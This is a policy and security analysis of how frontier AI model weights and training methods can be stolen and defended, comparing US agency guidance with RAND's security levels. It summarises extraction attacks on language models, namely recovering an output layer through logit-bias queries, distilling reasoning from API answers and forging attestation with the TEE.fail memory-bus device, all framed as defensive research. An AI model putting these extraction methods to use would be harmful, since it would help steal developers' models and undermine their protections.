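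Other parts of the memorandum could increase the number of copies that need protection. The White House wants to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. One way to do this is to run the model on government machines. The memorandum also orders the creation of exchanges where national security agencies can share data and models. Each agency that received a model would be the kind of deployer the 2024 guidance addresses. Section 5(e) calls for baseline AI security practices for these agencies, but not for the companies that develop the models.

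Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919) on 11 June 2025. It would require the NSA to develop an AI Security Playbook of strategies for defending advanced AI against theft by nation states and other well-resourced attackers.

The bill is the only one of these measures that connects theft with what a model can do. It covers AI with capabilities that would pose "a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". Its examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in cyber offence, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, and in self-improvement. This definition depends on capabilities rather than cost, so a cheap model could qualify because of its hacking ability.

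The bill's definition of theft covers model weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights", whether taken through cyber attacks, insiders, side channels or the exploitation of public interfaces. The NSA would have to look for vulnerabilities at AI developers and in their data centres, interview experts, and visit the facilities. It would also have to identify any security levels that would need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how the project would protect weights. Part of the playbook would be unclassified so that companies could use it. The bill states that the work on security levels does not authorise regulation or enforcement.

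The House referred the bill to its intelligence committee the day it was introduced, and it has made no progress since, according to *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) from the legislative tracker wtfvote.us. A Senate bill with almost the same name, S. 3202, had not passed either as of early 2026, according to *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

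Congress did enact a shorter provision, Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires NSA to develop and publish guidance to defend AI technologies from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". NSA must also identify security problems unique to AI, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary make progress if it gained access to them. The weights of an unreleased model would be one example.

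Section 6601 is therefore the most likely source of detailed advice for frontier developers. It sets no deadline, and it omits the bill's definition of dangerous capabilities and the bill's requirement to visit developers' facilities. NSA's online list of AI news showed no such guidance in July 2026, but the list was incomplete and also omitted the agentic AI guide. The law lets NSA publish classified or unclassified guidance. If NSA published only a classified version, developers' staff would need security clearances to read it, and customers could not use it to check what the developers had done.

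## How the controls compare with expert analysis of weight theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the main public study of how attackers might steal a model's weights. It came out in May 2024, a month after the joint deployment guidance, and sorts defensive measures into five levels by the strength of attacker each should help to stop. The agencies' controls range from the lowest level to the second highest, but the agencies leave out several measures that RAND considers necessary even against criminal groups and dishonest employees.

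### How RAND did the study

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. They also read academic papers, security reports, government documents and press coverage. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and military takeover. They included a vector if they found a real case of its use against any digital system, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had happened in secret.

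The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), and a matching security level (SL) for each. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Attacker class | Typical operation | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
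| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Defences against an attack normally begin at the lowest level where that attack scores above 1, so defences against bribery begin at SL3.

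### Errors in the figures

The total of 38 vectors is correct, but several other figures in RAND's study conflict or are wrong:

- **Number of experts:** the chapter on method lists 32 interviewees by type, while the conclusion gives 31.
- **Attacks that only states can carry out:** the main text counts eight, while a summary figure gives "about a dozen".
- **Cost of running a stolen model:** RAND converts $0.005 per thousand tokens into about $0.0065 per word. It should be per thousand words, so running the model is a thousand times cheaper than the printed figure suggests.
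- **Tamper resistance:** at SL5, RAND calls for hardware that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels.
- **Data quotas:** at SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on the weights if total output stays below 1% of the weights' size per year. It then gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts.

For a model with one terabyte of weights, those quotas would add up to:

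50 accounts × 1 gigabyte × 12 months = 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the weights

The last error matters most, because a developer that copied the example would allow 60 times the intended limit. A thief also may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that a copy with only four bits per weight would still work well. If the original uses one byte per weight, that copy is half the size, and the 50 quotas combined would be enough to copy it out in ten months. An attacker is unlikely to control all 50 accounts, but a developer should still set the total limit first and then divide it among its researchers.

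None of these errors changes which measures belong at which level.

### What expert judgement can show

RAND's list of attacks is the best-supported part of the study, because most entries come with documented cases. The scores are weaker evidence because they are estimates, not measurements of how often an OC3 attacker gets into an SL3 system. RAND describes them as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

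The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 would already stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They overwhelmingly agreed that sound, modern security basics are important and that confidential computing is promising.

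The study could also be biased in either direction. RAND warns that it may underestimate what states can do, since many of their operations never become public. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for companies that would have to pay for the measures, which could have made them more sceptical of the expensive ones. The study is therefore a good guide to what a developer has to defend against, but it cannot establish that an SL4 or SL5 system would stop the attackers it is designed to stop.

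### The joint controls on RAND's scale

The table places the main controls from the 2024 guidance on the scale. This mapping is an interpretation of the two documents' wording and does not come from RAND or the agencies. Some controls fall between levels.

| Joint control | Lowest level | Stricter version at a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Access for authorised staff only | SL1 | SL3: at most 20 to 100 people, depending on the type of access |
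| Encryption at rest, with keys in an HSM | SL1 for encryption, SL2 for managed keys | SL5: the weights themselves stay inside an HSM-like device |
| Phishing-resistant login | SL2 | None |
| External audits and penetration tests | SL2 | SL3: continuous testing, including by an elite outside team |
| Two-person access | SL3 for approval by several people | SL5: no one works with the system alone |
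| Hardened interfaces and minimal output | SL3 | SL4: specialised hardware on every external connection |
| Monitoring for bulk queries and unusual activity | SL3 | SL4: an alert for any communication outside known patterns |
| Isolated storage | SL4 | SL5: complete isolation from outside networks |
| Disabling unneeded communication hardware | SL4 | SL5: physical removal or disabling |
| Protection against emanations and side channels | SL4, for the simplest attacks | SL5: advanced measures such as injected noise |

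A contractor that adopted every control in the table would still not reach SL4, or even SL3, because the joint guidance omits measures from the lower levels:

| Measure missing from the 2024 guidance | First level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the number of copies | SL2 | From SL3, a few central locations, with at most 20 people able to make copies |
| Limits on outgoing data | SL3 | From SL4, hardware that limits output to about 5% of the weights' size per year |
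| Staff vetting | SL3 | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for those with access |
| Vetting of hardware suppliers | SL3 | From SL4, audits of the code inside the hardware |
| Sustained red-teaming | SL3 | Outside experts who receive employee credentials, the system's design and its code |
| A set number of independent defences | SL3 | Two layers, rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5 |
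| Confidential computing | SL4 | Protected hardware that releases only the model's answers |

NSA and its partners partly cover some of these measures. They recommend defence in depth without saying how many layers to use. They ask organisations to secure the supply chain for outside models and data, but don't ask them to vet hardware makers. They recommend external testing for systems that are ready to deploy, whereas RAND wants testing to continue for as long as the weights need protection. The 2025 data guidance partly fills the gap on confidential computing by recommending secure enclaves for processing.

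RAND is also more precise, with deadlines that an auditor could check. The agencies tell organisations to patch regularly, while RAND allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems at SL2, and seven days for critical updates at SL3.

The overlap between the two documents is weak evidence that the shared controls are the right ones, because the agencies probably drew on RAND's work. NSA and its partners write that weights "uniquely represent the result" of costly prerequisites for training, while RAND writes that they "uniquely represent the culmination" of those prerequisites. Both documents also argue, in similar words, that the variety of attacks calls for comprehensive defences. RAND had published an interim report in 2023, but the agencies do not list it among their sources.

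### A state service with a recruited insider

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit one of the 12 engineers at the defence contractor described earlier, to steal the weights of its one-terabyte model. RAND puts the chance that bribery or persuasion succeeds against a company with basic defences at 60–80% for a standard state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one. The engineer may not know who is paying, because a recruiter can pose as a business partner or someone who shares the engineer's political views.

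**Two-person access** raises the cost most clearly. The engineer cannot copy the weights alone, so the service needs a second recruit, or control of the approval system or the server's own account. If each recruitment had a 70% chance of success and the two were independent, the chance of getting both would be:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or 49%

This is only an illustration, but it shows that the rule can make theft much harder without making it unlikely. Approaching a second person also gives the contractor another chance to learn of the plot, since that person may report it.

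**Encryption** rules out simply taking a disk or backup, but offers less protection against an engineer whose job includes maintaining the running server.

**Isolated storage** stops the service's hackers from reaching the weights through the contractor's office network, so the service depends more on its recruit, who already has permission to work inside the restricted zone. **Hardware protections** remove some of the ways to take data out of that zone, such as USB ports and wireless cards.

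**Monitoring** forces the engineer to work slowly or find a plausible reason for each action. The theft then takes the service longer, but a state can wait.

**Hardened interfaces** could stop the engineer from obtaining the file if every tool lets staff use the weights but not export them. RAND calls for this at SL3. The joint guidance recommends only that organisations increase the effort an attacker needs, so a contractor could comply with a much weaker interface.

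If the engineer and an accomplice get past these controls, nothing in the guidance limits how fast the weights can leave. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them would take:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Under the hardware limit that RAND suggests for SL4, copying the full file over the network would take 20 years, and copying a version compressed to half the size would take ten. Some of RAND's experts found such limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and too damaging to legitimate work. The limit would suit this contractor because its 300 analysts mostly need text, which takes up little space. It would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the contractor would also need guards and searches.

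The service could avoid most of these controls by tampering with equipment before the contractor receives it. RAND's measures on hardware suppliers address this route, but the agencies' guidance does not.

### Protecting the methods behind the weights

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights uniquely defensible because no one can memorise or recite terabytes of numbers. An insider who cannot take the weights may still know how the developer trained them, and may be able to explain a training technique in a short conversation.

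Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's method to these techniques. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five "insight security levels" for the same five classes of attacker. They put the value of the techniques in terms of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months:

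2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

A developer could therefore do nearly three times as much each year with the same hardware. A rival that stole several years of these improvements would still need data and chips to train a model, but far fewer chips.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know the whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers can manage the first three levels, the third of which includes insider-threat programmes and separated networks. The top two levels could involve shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this might be impossible without government help.

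These measures add to weight security but do not replace it, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A developer can choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its techniques if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The joint guidance mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason weights are valuable, but has no controls for keeping those improvements secret.

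### Whether the top levels need government help

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They recommended new hardware, similar to a hardware security module (HSM), that would hold the weights, run or fine-tune the model, and have no function for releasing the weights. They knew of no such device.

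Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos* (2026), a memo for IAPS, also argue for government involvement. They wrote it after Anthropic judged the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. Their proposals are:

- technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with priority for research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware
- a small pilot, run with industry, to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible for running models and what they cost
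- an extension of NSA's existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, for voluntary threat detection and analysis.

Companies may also have too little reason to reach the top levels on their own. They may never have to pay for the harm that a theft does to others. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that don't.

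The argument for the agencies' approach is that basic controls reach far more organisations and stop most intrusions. A hospital can adopt phishing-resistant login and faster updates within months, but it cannot build a shielded data centre. RAND's study partly supports this argument. Its experts strongly endorsed security basics, and RAND advises organisations to get one level working properly before paying for the next. Serious breaches can also start with simple failures. The theft from the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. However, neither RAND nor the agencies estimate what share of intrusions the joint controls would stop, so the claim that they stop most is a reasonable expectation that has not been measured.

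The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different organisations in mind. The joint controls suit the hospital well, since it is unlikely to face an operation with 1,000 people and a billion dollars. A frontier developer whose model several governments want faces a greater threat. It could stop 99 intrusions out of 100 and still permanently lose control of the weights. Strong protection against hackers also does little to stop someone from getting the weights through bribery or a break-in. For such a developer, the joint controls are a necessary start, but RAND and IAPS have the better argument about what should follow.

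### Cost and timescale of reaching SL5

The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This suggests that SL5 is a long way off for most of them.

Nevo proposes a two- to three-year government programme led by the White House. It would start with small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and operate in partnership with companies. Nevo puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. The aim is to have SL5 available in case AI becomes critical to national security, even if developers do not use every measure immediately.

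*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar timetable for industry. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers and with government specialists. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as building facilities and influencing chip design.

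Under the draft, a developer would disconnect its whole SL5 network from outside networks and keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside it. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow theft even if the other defences failed. The developer would have to use encrypted physical media for larger transfers between enclaves. That could prevent it from training one model across several sites, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues leave unsolved.

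Current AI chips are another obstacle. According to the draft, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. New security features take years to build, so a developer that waits until it needs them will get them too late.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, is more optimistic. It concludes that companies or governments can build SL5 facilities today with proven technologies, including data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. These facilities would only run trained models, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would not protect a frontier developer's weights during training. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design still needs detailed work and a prototype.

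Even with better hardware, developers may still need government help, because states can recruit their staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of employee vetting and monitoring, but are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough to keep out agents of a capable state. If companies cannot, they will need access to government vetting or intelligence.

The US government has begun work on standards. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on a government framework for data centre security, the SL5 draft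 and a "RAND SL3 Standard". An SL3 standard could be useful sooner than one for SL5. If it follows the 2024 study, it would give auditors specific requirements on copies, outgoing data and staff access, which the joint guidance lacks.

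## What experiments show about the recommended controls

Researchers have tested two of the recommended controls in some detail. The 2023 and 2024 documents advise limiting what an interface returns, and the 2025 document advises running a model in hardware-protected areas. Limiting output protects the weights themselves fairly well but does little against distillation. Hardware protection now slows a model only slightly when a company runs it, but someone with physical access to the server can defeat part of the protection with equipment costing less than $1,000.

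### Copying small models through queries

For *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which the 2023 guidelines cite, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, so no customer lost anything. The targets were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are tiny compared with language models.

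Logistic regression shows why detailed answers help an attacker. The model multiplies each input, x, by a weight, w, adds the results and a constant, b, and converts the total into a probability, p. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the last step:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The attacker chooses the inputs, so each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights. A model that takes 100 input values has 101 unknowns, and 101 answers are normally enough to solve for them. Across the two services, Tramèr and colleagues needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to make copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The slowest attack took 35 minutes.

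If the service minimizes its output by returning only a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", the attacker no longer gets these equations. The researchers could still make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### One layer of a production language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to extract exact parameters from commercial language models through queries. The attack recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token it could produce next. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the results.

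The method works because a model may score 100,000 tokens but calculates all those scores from an internal state of only a few thousand numbers. After enough answers, each new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can find the model's width by counting the independent sets, and can use the same data to recover the last layer, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine.

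For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, at a cost of $200 and $800, and estimated that the whole layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. They also tested the method on open models, including LLaMA 65B, where the size of the layer is public:

8,192 × 32,000 ≈ 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of 65 billion

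That layer alone is not enough to run the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

The attack used two features of the interface. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let users raise or lower the score of any token. After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The attack was ten times cheaper with both features than with one, so a provider could refuse queries that combine them. The provider could also replace logit bias with a list of tokens the model must not produce.

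In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) reported that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider still offering token probabilities, and only for a handful of models. They also estimated that recovering more of the output layer than Carlini and colleagues had would require about $1,000 of queries for one of OpenAI's smallest models and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The calculations for the larger model would then take thousands of years with the methods they tested.

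Removing the probabilities is not enough if users can still set biases. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack on an interface that returned only the chosen token. In exact arithmetic, an attacker could use biases to learn the differences between scores but not the scores themselves. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the chosen token can depend on the size of the original scores. The attack used this to recover the whole output layer of a very small model (512 × 64 = 32,768 numbers).

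In Chen and Gong's tests, subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias removed this leak. But an attacker can still work out the differences between scores, so a provider would do better to remove logit bias if its customers don't need it.

Inner layers are harder to reach. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes an attack that recovered much of the structure of inner layers in small image models with 8,193 queries. The attack required sending chosen numbers directly into one internal block and reading its raw output, which an ordinary interface does not allow. Rounding the output or adding noise helped only until the researchers adjusted their measurements. An organisation that splits a model across several machines or services may expose this kind of access, and should protect it as carefully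 as the tools that fetch the weights.

### Distillation needs only the answers

A provider can hide scores and probabilities, but it has to return an answer, and a competitor can train another model on those answers. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much each type of output gives away. They trained a small model on school-level maths problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and treated the improvement as the private skill to steal. The student began as a copy of the same model without that training. After learning from 2,000 written answers, it scored 43.0%:

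(43.0 − 4.0) ÷ (44.6 − 4.0) ≈ 96% of the private skill

They repeated the experiment with a model trained for programming.

| What the student learns from | Maths skill recovered | Programming skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the likeliest tokens | 12% | 46% |
| Scores of all tokens | 56% | 44% |
| Ordinary written answers | 96% | 100% |

Hiding most of the scores made a large difference for maths and none for programming. Even so, it would not have protected the maths skill in practice, because an attacker who can read the answers doesn't need the scores. These results are close to the best an attacker could expect, since the two models had the same design and starting point and the attacker wanted only one narrow skill.

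Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tried a harder target, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which shows users a summary of its reasoning and the final answer. They trained one model to write plausible reasoning leading to each answer, then trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on the result. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

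| Test | Student before training | Trained on answers alone | Trained on reconstructed reasoning | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 71.2 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| JEEBench (physics, chemistry and maths) | 28.3 | 27.6 | 43.7 | 85.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.9 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 66.9 |

The student improved on two tests but stayed well below the original on all three. Even this overstates what it gained from GPT-5.4 mini, because the same student scored 72.2, 43.7 and 33.2 when Zhang and colleagues trained it directly on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. They expect their method to matter more when the target is much stronger than any model the attacker already has.

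Gains from distillation also depend on the difficulty of the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student model with 3 billion parameters learned from the worked solutions of three commercial models. Its score on easy maths problems rose from about 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on just the questions and final answers.

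Someone who steals the weights gets the original model's performance on every task. Someone who distils the model gets an approximation, limited by the student model's size and the questions asked, and has to pay for the queries, a starting model and the training. The performance gap can close with enough effort. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites distilled models that matched or surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost. It also warns that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training, so a distilled copy can be dangerous even if it is less capable.

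Companies with little computing power have the most to gain. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Monitoring for bulk queries, which NSA and its partners recommend, should work better against the extraction of weights than against distillation on this scale. Recovering the last layer of ada took up to 20 million queries. An attacker who wanted 10,000 answers could spread the work over 50 accounts and 30 days:

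10,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 7 queries per account per day

That is less than an ordinary user might send. A competitor trying to copy a broad range of skills, as in the large-scale campaigns Anthropic alleged in February 2026, would need many more answers and would be easier to notice.

### The speed cost of confidential computing

Operators will leave confidential computing off if it slows their models too much. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, ran several language models in turn on one Nvidia H100 chip, and processed 45–70% more work with the protection off. In other words, turning it on cost between 31% and 41% of the chip's capacity:

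1 − (1 ÷ 1.45) ≈ 31%

1 − (1 ÷ 1.70) ≈ 41%

Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting each model as it moved onto the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also cites earlier work that found data transfer was an important source of delay. A server that loads one model and keeps it on the chip avoids much of this loss. H100s do not encrypt the direct links between them. When a model needs several H100s, the chips have to communicate securely through the main processor instead, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*.

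Newer chips do much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai, compared the same server's performance with confidential computing on and off.

| Workload on Nvidia B200 chips | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
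| Running a model on eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software settings or workloads | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

Configuration affects the slowdown because the main processor sends instructions to the chip through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled all the instructions, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

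Loading the weights need not take long either. Each chip received encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes per second, so eight chips working in parallel could load the contractor's one-terabyte model in well under a minute:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ (8 × 10 gigabytes per second) = 12.5 seconds

Training slows down more because the chips spend more of their time exchanging encrypted data. At the measured rates, a 90-day training run would take about 99 to 102 days. This is only a rough guide for frontier developers, since they train on thousands of chips and the benchmark covered a single server. The benchmark also left out the time needed to start the protected system and check its attestation.

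### Physical attacks on protected hardware

The Blackwell benchmark measured speed but did not test security. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected areas in recent Intel and AMD server processors. They attached a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. SecurityWeek put the cost of the parts at less than $1,000.

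The attack works because the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same place always looks the same after encryption (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker who records enough traffic can learn which encrypted values stand for which data. The researchers used this to extract attestation keys, which a machine uses to sign evidence that its protection is working.

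An attacker with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected server look like a protected one. If the contractor's key service accepted the false evidence and released the key for the weights, the attacker could decrypt a copy of them. Nvidia's protection depends on that of the main processor, so the researchers could also run AI workloads unprotected and still pass Nvidia's checks.

The attacker needs physical access to a suitable machine, but it may not need to be one of the contractor's. A key service that trusts any genuine Intel or AMD processor could accept evidence signed with a key extracted from a server the attacker bought. The contractor can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from a list of machines it owns and keeping those machines in a locked room.

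Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device on the memory connection, but worked only with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* extended the approach to DDR5. Intel (2025) listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and replied that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

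Intel's position is hard to reconcile with one of the main reasons for buying confidential computing. A company that rents servers wants to keep its weights from the operators, who can open the machines. Asad and Grunseid name "someone with physical access" among the parties that confidential computing should keep out, yet they ran their benchmark on an Intel Xeon 6 processor.

Some attacks need no device on the memory connection. A timeline from Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated the integrity protection of AMD's protected areas, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used patterns in encrypted data to extract model weights. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, so operators need to install updates promptly even on protected machines.

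Despite these attacks, confidential computing is still worth using against remote intruders and administrators who cannot touch the hardware.

### Testing layers and people

Each of these experiments tested one control, while the agencies recommend using several together. To use the *TEE.fail* method on the contractor's own server, an attacker would also have to enter the locked room, attach the device and avoid notice while it recorded. The experiment did not measure how likely that is.

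Nor can defenders simply multiply the results of separate tests. Suppose two controls each fail against 10% of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in:

10% × 10% = 1% of attacks

If the same engineer administers both controls, a single bribe could defeat them together, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

Even tests of the same control can be hard to compare. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that researchers have no shared way to state how strong an attacker they assumed. It proposes reporting how many queries the attacker may make and how many different prompts are available. Without those figures, a provider can't tell whether a defence that worked in one study would withstand a larger campaign.

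Researchers have hardly tested two-person rules and insider monitoring for model weights at all. A developer could run its own trial by authorising some employees to try to copy a decoy file and counting how often a colleague or an alert stopped them. Small teams would learn only a limited amount from this. If the contractor's 12 engineers each made one attempt and all 12 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, because a run of 12 failures would then happen about one time in 20:

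(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

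## What incidents and company practice show

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that an outsider stole a frontier developer's weights. Models and trade secrets have leaked in other ways, and the joint controls would have helped more in some of these cases than in others.

| Case | What got out | Closest joint control | Could it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Access controls at each recipient | Not much, because too many people held a copy |
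| A Mistral model, 2024 | A compressed copy of the weights | Two-person access and hardened interfaces at the customer | Probably |
| Google and Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Documents about chips and software | Monitoring of staff behavior | Possibly |
| Six Chinese developers, since late 2024 (alleged) | Models' answers | Monitoring for bulk queries | Partly |

The first three cases began before the agencies published the 2024 controls, so the last column is a judgement about what those controls would have done.

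### Leaks by people who had permission

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights continued to circulate.

Stronger storage at Meta would not have prevented this, because Meta had sent out the file on purpose. The 2024 controls would have applied to each recipient separately, and a university group of three people could hardly run a two-person rule. The number of copies was the bigger problem. If 200 groups each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be:

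1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

RAND's limits on copies address this directly, but the joint guidance has none. Meta could also have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers work with them there, though the researchers would have had less freedom to study the model.

The Mistral leak is closer to what the agencies had in mind. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as an old model that had been watermarked and quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight).

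That customer held another company's model, much like the defence contractor in the earlier examples. The employee would have needed an accomplice if the customer had required a second person for any access to the file, or a way around the tools if staff had been given only tools that could run the model but not export it. The watermark could help Mistral trace the copy but not recover it.

### The Google case

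Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During this period he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

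The Justice Department lists stolen secrets about Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a network card, but does not mention model weights. These secrets concern how to train and run models, and RAND's later work on algorithmic insights treats their theft as a problem separate from the theft of weights.

The case has shrunk since the verdict:

- **January 2026:** a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.
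- **August 2026:** the judge overturned the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).
- **September 2026:** the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported.

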